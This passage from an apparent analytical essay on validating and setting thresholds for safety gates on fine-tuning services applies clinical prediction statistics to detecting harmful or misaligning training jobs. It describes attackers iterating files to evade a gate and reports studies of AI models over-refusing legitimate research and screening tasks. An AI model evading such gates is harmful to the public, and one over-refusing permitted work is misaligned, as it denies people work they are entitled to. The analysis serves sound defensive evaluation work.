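One of the simplest things to validate is whether a score predicts the right number of failures overall, as measured by the observed-to-expected ratio. Suppose that N jobs each fail with probability φ. The number of failures then has a mean of Nφ and a variance of Nφ(1 − φ). Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives (1 − φ)/(Nφ), which is approximately the variance of the ratio's logarithm. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the square root of this as the standard error (SE), following earlier work by Riley's group. Solving for the number of jobs gives

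n = (1 − base rate) / (base rate × SE²)

With an SE of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from the estimate divided by about 1.22 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.22. For example, if the score predicts 100 failures and 100 occur, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 0.82 and 1.22. The next table shows how many jobs are needed to reach this SE.

| Base rate | Jobs needed | Failures expected among them |
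|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 22% | 355 | 78 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 100 |

When failures are rare, the study needs about 100 of them, whatever the base rate. At $120 per fine-tune, as in Egler and colleagues' study, 355 runs would cost about $43,000 and 9,900 runs about $1.2 million. An academic team could probably afford only the 355-run study.

A company usually doesn't know its base rate before the study. If it plans for 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the 9,900 jobs will contain only about 50 failures and the SE will be 0.14. Planning for a number of failures would be safer than planning for a number of jobs. The overall ratio needs 100 failures, and a good calibration curve needs about 200. But a company that only wants to know whether using the score is better than not using it may need fewer jobs. In a case study of a formula for hospital patients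 with COVID-19, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that answering this question required considerably smaller samples than estimating calibration precisely.

These calculations treat the score as fixed, but a team that built it from different jobs would have got a somewhat different score. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the uncertainty in a validation result into two parts, one from building the formula on limited data and one from testing it on limited data. In their example, building the formula on limited data accounted for 12% of the variance for the Brier score and 78% for the calibration slope. The usual confidence interval leaves out this source of uncertainty. Including it would make the interval for the calibration slope about 2.1 times as wide (1/√0.22).

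If a company will use one fixed score, it only needs to know how well that score works. If it rebuilds the score every few months from recent jobs, one good validation is weaker evidence for the next version, and a wider interval that includes variation between versions better reflects the uncertainty.

### Adding more failures to the sample

Evaluators can avoid thousands of harmless runs by using an enriched sample, which deliberately contains a higher proportion of failures than the service normally sees. If half the jobs in the study fail, 100 jobs are enough for an SE of 0.1. Chen and colleagues' benchmark is enriched because the team wrote many of its datasets to teach specific failures, so the 22% failure rate in its test set doesn't measure how often real customers' jobs fail.

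Predicted probabilities from a sample enriched with failures are too high for the real service, so a company must correct them before using them there. Enrichment can also make discrimination look better than it is. If the added failures come from openly harmful datasets and the harmless jobs are plain questions and answers, almost any score can tell them apart. Real customers also submit borderline jobs, and a gate is most likely to make mistakes on those. Adding realistic borderline jobs would make a much better test, but somebody has to find or write them.

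A company can avoid artificial data by using the scores to choose which of its real jobs to train and test. In a hypothetical case with 10,000 jobs, the company trains and tests the 500 with the highest scores and a random 500 of the other 9,500. It finds 60 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. Each job in the second group represents 19 jobs, so the company estimates that there are 38 failures among the 9,500 and 98 in total. The top 500 contain about 61% of the estimated total.

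This takes a tenth of the runs, but the 61% estimate depends on just two failures. It would be 76% with one failure and 51% with three, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 93%. The method therefore works well for estimating how many flagged jobs are harmless, but badly for estimating how many dangerous jobs the gate misses. To estimate the misses precisely, the company has to test many jobs that scored as safe, and nearly all of them will turn out to be harmless.

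### Cases that come from the same fine-tune

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Chen and colleagues' 426 test cases are not, because they come from 27 pairs of model and dataset, each tested for 15 or 16 kinds of failure. The team found that a dataset that causes one kind of failure usually causes many. For example, a dataset that makes a model deceptive will often make it sycophantic too.

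Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

independent cases ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of cases, m is the average number per group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Here m is 426/27, or about 15.8. The study does not report ρ. If it is 0.3, the 426 cases are worth about 78 independent ones.

The next table shows how this would affect the confidence interval for the forecaster's AUROC, using the standard-error formula from Sadatsafavi and colleagues.

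| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent cases | Approximate 95% interval for the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 426 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 172 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 78 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.65 to 0.95 |

These intervals are rough because part of the AUROC comes from comparing different failures within the same fine-tuned model, and correlation may affect those comparisons less. But the published standard error is probably too small. It closely matches the first row, and the team calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples of individual cases, which ignores the grouping.

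Other results in the same study support this. When the team split the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. They attribute this range to real differences between combinations of model and dataset, not to noise in the forecaster. That may be right, but it makes little practical difference to a company, which will also be working with one particular set of models and datasets, not an average one.

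The team did allow for grouping in their separate audit of simulated conversations, and the intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. The 1,500 conversations came in 15 groups of 100. With groups that large, by the same formula, a correlation of only about 0.06 to 0.10 within groups would be enough to widen the intervals this much.

The 27 pairs are not independent. They involve only five models and nine datasets, and six of those datasets are versions of UltraChat with different amounts of sycophantic data mixed in. In effect, the forecaster has been tested on four new sources of data. The AUROC of 0.80 is good evidence that it works on these four, but weak evidence that it will work on a new customer's file.

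On a real service, the groups would often be customers. One firm may submit ten versions of the same dataset while it looks for the best settings, and all ten are likely to pass or fail together. If every customer submitted ten jobs whose results had a correlation of 0.3, the number of jobs needed at a 1% base rate would rise from 9,900 to about 36,600. The company running the service could keep the number lower by including only one job from each customer. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues would learn more by fine-tuning on ten unrelated datasets than by testing their existing models for ten more kinds of failure.

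## What happens when customers, models and attackers change?

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because it raised too many false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% in six weeks. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

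Dataset shift is any difference between the cases used to develop a risk score and the cases it later scores. A fine-tuning service can expect a lot of it, because its customers, base models and settings all change.

### A new mix, a new base rate or a new relation

Let X stand for what a score measures about a job, and Y for whether the trained model fails.

In covariate shift, the mix of jobs, P(X), changes, but the risk of a job with given features, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a service that used to receive mostly customer-support conversations might start to receive mostly code. A score that captures the true relation between features and risk will still be right, but one that only fitted the old mix may fail. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes a simulation in which a simple linear classifier did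 badly when the patients became older, while a more flexible one did well. Flexibility does not always help, though, since Chen and colleagues' flexible forecasters did worse than logistic regression on new models and datasets.

In prior probability shift, the base rate P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same, so failing jobs still look like earlier failing jobs, and harmless jobs like earlier harmless ones. This might happen when a company closes its service to new customers, as OpenAI did in May 2026, if established customers submit fewer harmful jobs.

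In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same data carries a different risk. Replacing the base model can cause concept shift, since Domingues and colleagues found that the same datasets misaligned some models far more than others. COVID-19 vaccines caused a similar shift in medicine. According to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, a model trained on pre-vaccine patients to predict deaths would dangerously overestimate the risk after vaccines were introduced.

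Shift can also be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. The model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients. A fine-tuning company may replace its base models several times over that many years.

### Correcting for a new base rate

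A changed base rate is the easiest shift to repair, because Bayes' rule gives the correction directly. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. If π_old is the base rate in the cases used to build the score and π_new is the base rate on the service, then

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a company builds a score on a sample with 22% failures, the rate in Chen and colleagues' test set, and uses it on a service where 1% of jobs fail. A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1, so the corrected odds are

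1 × (0.01 / 0.99) ÷ (0.22 / 0.78) = 0.036

The correction turns a predicted risk of 50% into about 3.5%, and one of 90% into 24%. If the company wants to refuse jobs with a true risk above 10%, it should refuse only those with an uncorrected prediction above about 76%. Without the correction, it would also refuse every job predicted at 50%, and about 28 in 29 of those customers would be harmless.

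The correction multiplies every job's odds by the same number, so it changes the calibration intercept but not the slope or the ranking of jobs.

The adjusted probability depends heavily on the new base rate, which the company may not know well. A predicted 50% becomes 1.8% if the true rate is 0.5%, and 6.7% if it is 2%. The old and new base rates must also use the same unit. The 22% in Chen and colleagues' study is a share of combinations of model, dataset and failure mode, not of jobs. A job that can fail in any of 16 ways will fail more often than a typical combination.

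The formula also assumes that failing jobs on the service resemble failing jobs in the sample. This is doubtful when the sample is a benchmark whose developers wrote many of the datasets to teach particular failures. The corrected figure is a much better starting point than 50%, but the company still has to check it against finished jobs.

### A heart model with inflated risks

*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The model looks for patients whose main pumping chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Its average predicted risk for 4,092 patients from three sites not involved in its development was 28.4%, but only 8.7% of them had the condition.

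The team then recalibrated the model on 3,295 patients from other sites, using Platt scaling.

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 28.4% | 8.6% |
| Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | −2.01 | 0.02 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Brier score | 0.121 | 0.061 |
| AUROC | 0.878 | 0.878 |

Always predicting 8.7% would give a Brier score of 0.080. The original probabilities scored worse than that, and the recalibrated ones scored 23% better. After the team converted its threshold to the new scale, the model flagged exactly the same patients as before.

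The team attributes the inflated risks to its training method. In the training set, 22.5% of patients had the condition. To make the model more sensitive, the team doubled the number of heartbeats from these patients and gave each one 1.52 times the normal weight. By a rough calculation, this raised the effective base rate to 47%. The base-rate formula predicts a calibration intercept of about −2.2, close to the measured −2.01. About half of the error comes from the enriched sample and the rest from the extra weighting. A company that trains a score on extra harmful examples should expect the same effect.

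This was a favourable case for recalibration because the patients used to recalibrate the model came from the same three health systems as the test patients and had almost the same base rate (8.71% and 8.72%). A company whose base rate keeps changing will have to keep recalibrating.

### Attackers adapt to the score

Medicine's nearest equivalent to attackers adapting to a risk score is probably a change in financial incentives, since patients don't change their vital signs to get a lower score. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter reports that after US authorities introduced new diagnosis codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. A formula that relied on those codes could have become badly wrong, although nobody was trying to defeat it.

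Attackers trying to defeat the gate can submit a file, see whether it passes, change it and try again. Chen and colleagues found that data can pass a content screen and still weaken a model.

The base-rate correction assumes that new harmful jobs look like old ones. This stops being true when attackers adapt, because their jobs then cluster at low scores. In an invented example, a gate accepts 1,000 jobs with a predicted risk of 1%, and 10 of them fail, as predicted. If 20 attackers then learn to produce files that score in this range, 30 of 1,020 jobs fail, which is nearly 3%, while the predicted risk is still 1%.

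Attackers can also retry after a refusal. If a gate catches 90% of harmful jobs and each attempt is independent, an attacker with ten attempts will get at least one job through 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a near-copy of a refused file will probably also fail, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 65%. A company can limit resubmissions or avoid telling customers which examples caused a refusal, but withholding the reason makes it harder for honest customers to fix their files.

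Validation can still support fairly strong claims about ordinary customers. They do not write their data to fool the gate, so the false positive rate measured on their jobs and the detection rate for accidental damage should both hold until their data, the models or the settings change.

A detection rate measured against attackers applies only to the attacks in the test and to people with the same knowledge, skill and number of attempts as the testers. For example, a company could report that outside specialists who saw every decision got 3 of 40 harmful jobs past the gate in two weeks. That would be useful, but it would not give the probability that the next attacker fails, because nobody can draw a random sample of attacks that people have yet to invent. Even if all 40 jobs had been stopped, that would be only weak evidence that nobody can beat the gate.

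### A gate hides its own errors

When a gate refuses a job, nobody trains the model, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed. In the invented example of 100 jobs, the company ran every job, including the 20 that the gate flagged. If it had refused those 20, it would know only that 2 of the 80 accepted jobs turned out badly. Its records would be the same whether all 20 refused jobs were dangerous or none were. In the first case, the gate would have caught 20 of 22 dangerous jobs, or 91%. In the second, it would have caught neither of the 2 dangerous jobs and wrongly refused 20 of 98 harmless ones.

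Courts and lenders have the same difficulty. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Lenders likewise have repayment records only for people they lent to. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn that testing a credit score only on accepted applicants overstates how well it will work on everyone who applies.

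In medicine, the missing outcomes are usually those of patients whom a test did *not* flag, because doctors have less reason to investigate them. The resulting error is called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People scanned | People who had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
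|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. When the results are scaled up to everyone scanned, the estimate falls to about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

The errors can be just as large with real patients. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyses a heart test on 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom had the definitive examination. Correcting for the patients who were not examined lowers the test's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raises its estimated specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%. This correction assumes that the decision to examine a patient depended only on the test result, which the data alone cannot confirm or rule out. A method that lets the decision depend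 on the disease itself, as when doctors notice other signs of it, gives a sensitivity of 71.2%.

A fine-tuning company cannot count its false alarms if it refuses high-scoring jobs and tests only the rest. If it instead tests only the high-scoring jobs and releases the others, it cannot count its misses, and there may be many. In one prostate cancer trial, 17% of men with a blood-test result below 3 ng/ml had cancer on biopsy, according to *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship*.

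### Training a random sample of refused jobs

The best remedy is to choose some of the refused jobs at random and find out what would have happened if they had been accepted. A few lenders have done this by approving a random sample of applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls a comparison on such a sample the "acid test" but notes that it is costly, because the lender must lend to people it would normally turn down.

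A fine-tuning company has a considerable advantage here, because it can train and test a refused model without releasing it. The procedure could work like this:

1. Fix the share of refused jobs to train, and select them with a random number generator.
2. Train each job on the model and settings the customer requested, in an isolated system with no internet access and very few authorised staff.
3. Give the model the same tests as accepted models, without showing the graders its score.
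4. Record the score, the version of the gate and the result, then delete the model.
5. Weight each result by the inverse of the sampling share. If the company trains one refused job in five, each counts as five.

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 jobs and refuses 500. It trains and tests a random 100 of those, and 30 fail, so it estimates that 150 of the 500 were dangerous and 350 harmless. It also tests all 9,500 accepted jobs and finds 20 failures. The gate therefore caught about 150 of 170 dangerous jobs, or 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 91%. It wrongly refused about 350 of 9,830 harmless ones, or 3.6%. At $120 per fine-tune, the average in Egler and colleagues' study, training the sample would cost $12,000.

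The estimate is this precise only because the company tested every accepted job. If it had tested only a small sample, the estimate would again depend on a few failures. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive examination. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

Random selection removes doubt about why some jobs have outcomes and others do not. If staff chose the refused jobs that looked most innocent, they would overestimate the number of false alarms, and weighting the results by score would not correct the overestimate.

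A company needs its customers' permission to train on data it has refused, and it may consider some jobs too dangerous to train even in isolation. It should report the outcomes of jobs it can't or won't train as unknown rather than count them as correct refusals. Tests can also miss hidden behaviour in the models it does train, as they can in any model.

### Monitoring and alarm rules

Some shifts are visible before any outcomes arrive. A gate that receives 1,000 jobs a week and normally flags 5% of them should flag about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. A simple rule would raise an alarm when the weekly count exceeds 70. One customer submitting many versions of the same file could trigger the alarm, so counting flagged customers may work better than counting flagged jobs.

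More elaborate methods compare the whole distribution of predictions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested one on records from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. The researchers found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but with a 14-day moving window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Their model made better predictions during the pandemic when they updated it in response to detected shifts.

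This kind of monitoring cannot detect every shift. If a company scores only the text of a file, replacing the base model may change how dangerous the file is without changing its score. Attackers who aim for low scores may not trigger an alarm either. The company therefore also needs to compare its predictions with test results.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes doing this with a CUSUM chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence until they reach an alarm level. A simple chart of this type looks for a doubling of the odds of failure. After each job with predicted risk p, the total changes by

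ln(2 / (1 + p)) if the model fails, or −ln(1 + p) if it does not

The total never goes below zero. For a job with a predicted risk of 1%, a failure adds 0.68 and a pass subtracts 0.01, so a cluster of failures raises an alarm but occasional failures do not. If the alarm level is 3 and every job has a predicted risk of 1%, the chart would take about 600 jobs on average to detect a doubling of the odds, by which time about 12 models would have failed. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

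*dashi* (2026), which describes software for analysing shifts in medical data, recommends monitoring each source of data separately. For a fine-tuning company, this would mean a chart for each base model, so that good results on one cannot hide failures on another. But each chart would cover fewer jobs and take longer to raise an alarm.

The gate can also change. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer fine-tuning an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini reported that a dataset that had previously passed was now failing with the same seed and settings. The dataset paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update" to prevent a recurrence, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying.

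This is weak evidence that the gate had changed, because it is one customer's account, without the data or test results, and the reply gives no cause. The failed check tested the trained model rather than scoring the data, so chance differences in training or testing might have turned a narrow pass into a failure. A company could investigate such complaints by keeping some old files and trained models and rerunning the gate on them after every update. If the verdicts on the same models changed more than they normally do between repeated tests, the gate would be responsible.

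### When to recalibrate and when to rebuild

An alarm does not identify its cause, so the company should first look for simple errors, such as a change in file format. After that, the pattern of results suggests what to do:

| What the company finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| More jobs of a new type, but correct probabilities | Keep the score and check the new type separately |
| Risks too high or too low by a similar factor in the odds | Adjust the intercept |
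| Correct ranking, but risks too extreme or too moderate | Refit the intercept and slope |
| High-scoring jobs no longer fail more often than low-scoring ones | Rebuild the score |
| A new base model or a new definition of failure | Test the score again before using it to refuse jobs |

This broadly follows Finlayson and colleagues, who recommend recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common and retraining it when new treatments change the disease's course. They also suggest running a model in a new setting without showing its output to doctors. For a new base model, a company could similarly score every job without refusing any because of its score, then test all the trained models before release.

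Recalibrating a score after a few alarming failures can make it worse. Ebrahim found that even recalibrating on 100 cases could make predictions worse. If the company learns only from accepted jobs, each rebuilt score will also be based on less evidence about the most dangerous data than the one before. The random sample of refused jobs is therefore as useful for rebuilding a score as for testing it.

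## Where should the threshold lie, and does blocking do more good than harm?

A company that has tested its gate on recent jobs knows what share of harmful jobs the gate catches and what share of harmless ones it flags. To decide whether to refuse anyone, the company also needs to know how many harmful jobs customers submit, and how bad it is to miss a harmful job or refuse a harmless one.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary blood marker for aggressive prostate cancer. Of 100 men who would all normally have a biopsy, 25 have the cancer. Relying on the marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers. The marker's sensitivity is 88% and its specificity 33%, but neither figure shows whether this is a good trade. To judge that, someone has to decide how many unnecessary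 biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer.

### How many flagged jobs are really harmful

With all its tools, the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose a company uses this agent as a gate for 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. It flags about 56 of the harmful jobs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 36% of the flagged jobs are harmful. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV):

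PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 1 job in 1,000 is harmful, the PPV falls to 5%, and 19 of every 20 refused customers have done nothing wrong. The PPV depends just as much on the false positive rate, whose 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4% even if all the audits were independent. With 1 harmful job in 100, the PPV is 95% at the lower end of that interval and just under 10% at the upper end. A company therefore can't tell from the experiment whether nearly all its flagged jobs would be harmful or fewer than one in ten.

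Counting correct decisions doesn't help either. If 1 job in 100 is harmful and the false positive rate is 1%, the gate makes the right decision on 98.6% of jobs, while accepting every job would be right 99% of the time. Having no gate scores better only because this measure gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a dangerous model.

### From relative costs to a threshold

The threshold probability is the risk at which refusing a job and accepting it are equally good. By the earlier rule, it equals F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a wrongful refusal and M is the loss from training a dangerous model. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) defines such losses as differences between outcomes. For a fine-tuning company, F is the value of accepting a harmless job minus the value of refusing it, and M is the value of refusing a harmful job minus the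 value of accepting it. M is therefore the harm that a refusal prevents. This may be less than the total harm the model would do, because a refused attacker might train an openly available model instead. If half of all refused attackers do the same damage elsewhere, M falls from 9 times F to 4.5 times F, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

Few people can put a number on M directly. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one aggressive cancer. A doctor who answers "no more than ten" accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the threshold is 10%. A company could ask its staff how many jobs they would refuse in order to stop one harmful job. An answer of 2 gives a threshold of 50%, and an answer of 100 gives 1%.

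### Comparing the gate with no gate

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the threshold into a way of judging a whole prediction model. Someone's threshold reveals how they weigh a false alarm against a miss, so it can put both on the same scale:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of harmful jobs refused, FP the number of harmless jobs refused, and N the number of all jobs. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as one ninth of a harmful job. For the 10,000 jobs above, the gate's net benefit, multiplied by 10,000 to make it easier to read, is

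56.2 − 99 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 45.2

The gate does as much good as stopping 45 harmful jobs without refusing any harmless ones. At a threshold of 50%, however, a false alarm is as bad as a miss, and the result is 56.2 − 99 = −42.8, so a company with that threshold should not use the gate to refuse jobs.

A gate also has to do better than refusing everyone, as the marker example shows. At a threshold of 10%, using the marker has a net benefit of 16.4 per 100 men, compared with 16.7 for performing a biopsy on every man. The marker is better only at thresholds above about 11%. The table shows the same comparison for the gate.

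| Policy for 10,000 jobs | Harmful jobs refused | Harmless jobs refused | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the gate | 56.2 | 99 | 45.2 | −42.8 |
| Refuse every job | 100 | 9,900 | −1,000 | −9,800 |

The gate does better than accepting every job at any threshold below about 36%, which is the PPV, because refusing the flagged jobs is worthwhile exactly when the share of them that is harmful exceeds the threshold. It also does better than refusing every job if the threshold is above about 0.45%, the share of accepted jobs that are harmful.

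People can disagree about how bad each kind of error is and still agree on using the gate, as long as their estimates fall within those limits. The next table gives the limits as the number of wrongful refusals that are as bad as one missed harmful job. If that number is below the range, the company should accept every job, and if it is above the range, the company should refuse every job.

| Harmful jobs | False positive rate | Flagged jobs that are harmful | Gate is the best of the three policies if a miss is as bad as |
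|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 36% | 1.8 to 224 wrongful refusals |
| 1 in 100 | 5.4% | 9.5% | 9.5 to 214 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5.3% | 18 to 2,260 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 1.0% | 96 to 2,160 |

People with very different values could all support the gate in the case in the first row. A company that considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal should use the gate only in that case. To decide, it would probably learn more from measuring its base rate and false positive rate than from refining its estimate of how much worse a miss is.

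Egler and colleagues say their agent needs more work before companies can deploy it, because attackers could still often get past it. This is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but a gate that misses 44% of harmful jobs can still be better than none.

Net benefit also helps with setting the gate. With all its tools, the agent detects 60.1% of harmful fine-tunes at a 5% false positive rate. A company that used this setting instead of the 1% setting would stop about 4 more harmful jobs in 10,000 and refuse 396 more harmless ones. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit would fall from 45.2 to 5.1. Youden's index, a common summary that subtracts the false positive rate from the sensitivity, is almost the same for the two settings, at 0.552 and 0.551. It ranks settings the same way as net benefit only when the threshold equals the base rate, which here means treating a miss as 99 times as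 bad as a false alarm.

A company should recalculate net benefit using its own base rate of harmful fine-tunes, as *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* (2014) recommends for medicine. In the auditing experiment, 160 of the 260 audits examined harmful fine-tunes. With that mix and a threshold of 10%, refusing every fine-tune has a net benefit of 0.57 and using the gate has a net benefit of 0.35, so the raw results would favour closing the service.

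A decision curve plots each policy's net benefit against the threshold. For a score that gives probabilities, the analyst recounts the true and false positives at each threshold, so probabilities that are wrong near the threshold reduce the net benefit. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), researchers often misuse the curve by picking the threshold where their model looks best. Researchers should first use the costs to set a reasonable range of thresholds, then check whether the model is useful within that range.

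### Who pays for the mistakes

A refused customer loses the time spent preparing the data and perhaps the whole project. Wrongful refusals are most likely for customers whose legitimate work involves disturbing material, such as a clinic with transcripts about self-harm, a law firm with evidence from violent crimes, or a security team with examples of malicious code. An overall false positive rate can hide how often the gate refuses these customers. If they submit 5% of harmless jobs but account for all the false positives, an overall rate of 1% means that the gate refuses 20% of their harmless jobs.

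Customers' complaints give some idea of the consequences of blocking. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who studies political debate reports that OpenAI refused their training data and later a public benchmark dataset of political tweets. The error message did not identify the offending examples. Support suggested removing them, but the academic needed the full dataset to keep the results comparable with earlier ones. A month after emailing two OpenAI teams, the academic had received no reply.

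In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer whose examples had almost all passed OpenAI's public moderation tool asks whether the company applies a hidden limit to a file's total risk. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer says OpenAI flagged data about a programming language as harassment. OpenAI's support system said it had not charged for the failed job, but the customer had already spent a week trying to get another job through. Ayala's organisation had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but its training data still had to pass the check.

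These are anecdotes from people with a grievance, and nobody else in the threads could inspect their data. Customers whose jobs pass have little reason to post, so we can't tell from the complaints how common false refusals are. But in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work at OpenAI acknowledged the problem, writing "I wish we had better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not".

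Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reports how many harmless fine-tuning jobs it blocks, so the closest measurements come from prompts to finished models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 47 legitimate research tasks on human proteins with no known biosecurity risk, five times each. The models refused 20.0% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused every task in the riskiest group, which involved toxins and dangerous pathogens, so the newer model's higher refusal rate brought no gain there. Those tasks also had a legitimate research purpose, so some refusals counted as correct may have been mistakes too.

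False positive rates can be much lower on ordinary material. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests HERALD, a classifier that detects harmful prompts from how a model processes them layer by layer. On seven sets of harmless prompts, HERALD flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on the model. It flagged none of the code or school maths prompts but 2.9% to 6.1% of those from Alpaca. A company should measure false refusals separately for specialist customers, because results on ordinary prompts may be a poor guide to the rate for those customers.

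A language model used to screen data may refuse to do so. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of 100 harmless biological sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 as their auditor partly because Claude Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with coded messages and material on weapons of mass destruction. If a company refuses fine-tuning jobs because their audits are unfinished, much of the harm will fall on biologists.

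The public bears most of the harm when a customer uses a dangerous model for fraud or violence. A company that counts only its own legal costs and damaged reputation will therefore set M too low and accept too many risky jobs. But if it counts its lost fee for a refused job and ignores the customer's lost project, it will also set F too low and refuse too many jobs. These errors push the threshold in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

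### Milder actions justify lower thresholds

A company can do other things with a risky job besides refusing it. The benefit of a milder action is smaller if it prevents only part of the harm, but its cost may be smaller still. Suppose that an action costs k for each job it is used on and prevents a share e of the harm M. It is worth taking when

p × e × M > k, or equivalently p > k / (e × M)

The same reasoning applies in medicine. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and prevents 10% of heart attacks. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth giving to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

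The next table applies this to fine-tuning, using invented values for harm. A wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and a dangerous model as 9. For simplicity, we assume that refusing a harmful job prevents all of its harm and causes none.

| Action | Cost per job | Share of harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job | 1 (harmless jobs only) | All | 10% |
| Filter out the riskiest examples | 0.2 | Half | 4.4% |
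| Send the data to a human reviewer | 0.1 | Two thirds | 1.7% |
| Add examples of refusing harmful requests | 0.05 | Half | 1.1% |
| Run extra tests after training | 0.02 | Half | 0.4% |

Flags that do net harm when they lead to refusals can do net good when they lead to a milder response. From the data alone, the auditing agent detects 43.1% of harmful fine-tunes at a 5% false positive rate. In 10,000 jobs with 100 harmful ones, it would flag about 43 harmful jobs and 495 harmless ones. A 10% threshold for refusal counts each harmless job refused as one-ninth of a harmful job caught, so refusing every flagged job has a net benefit of 43.1 − 495/9, or −11.9.

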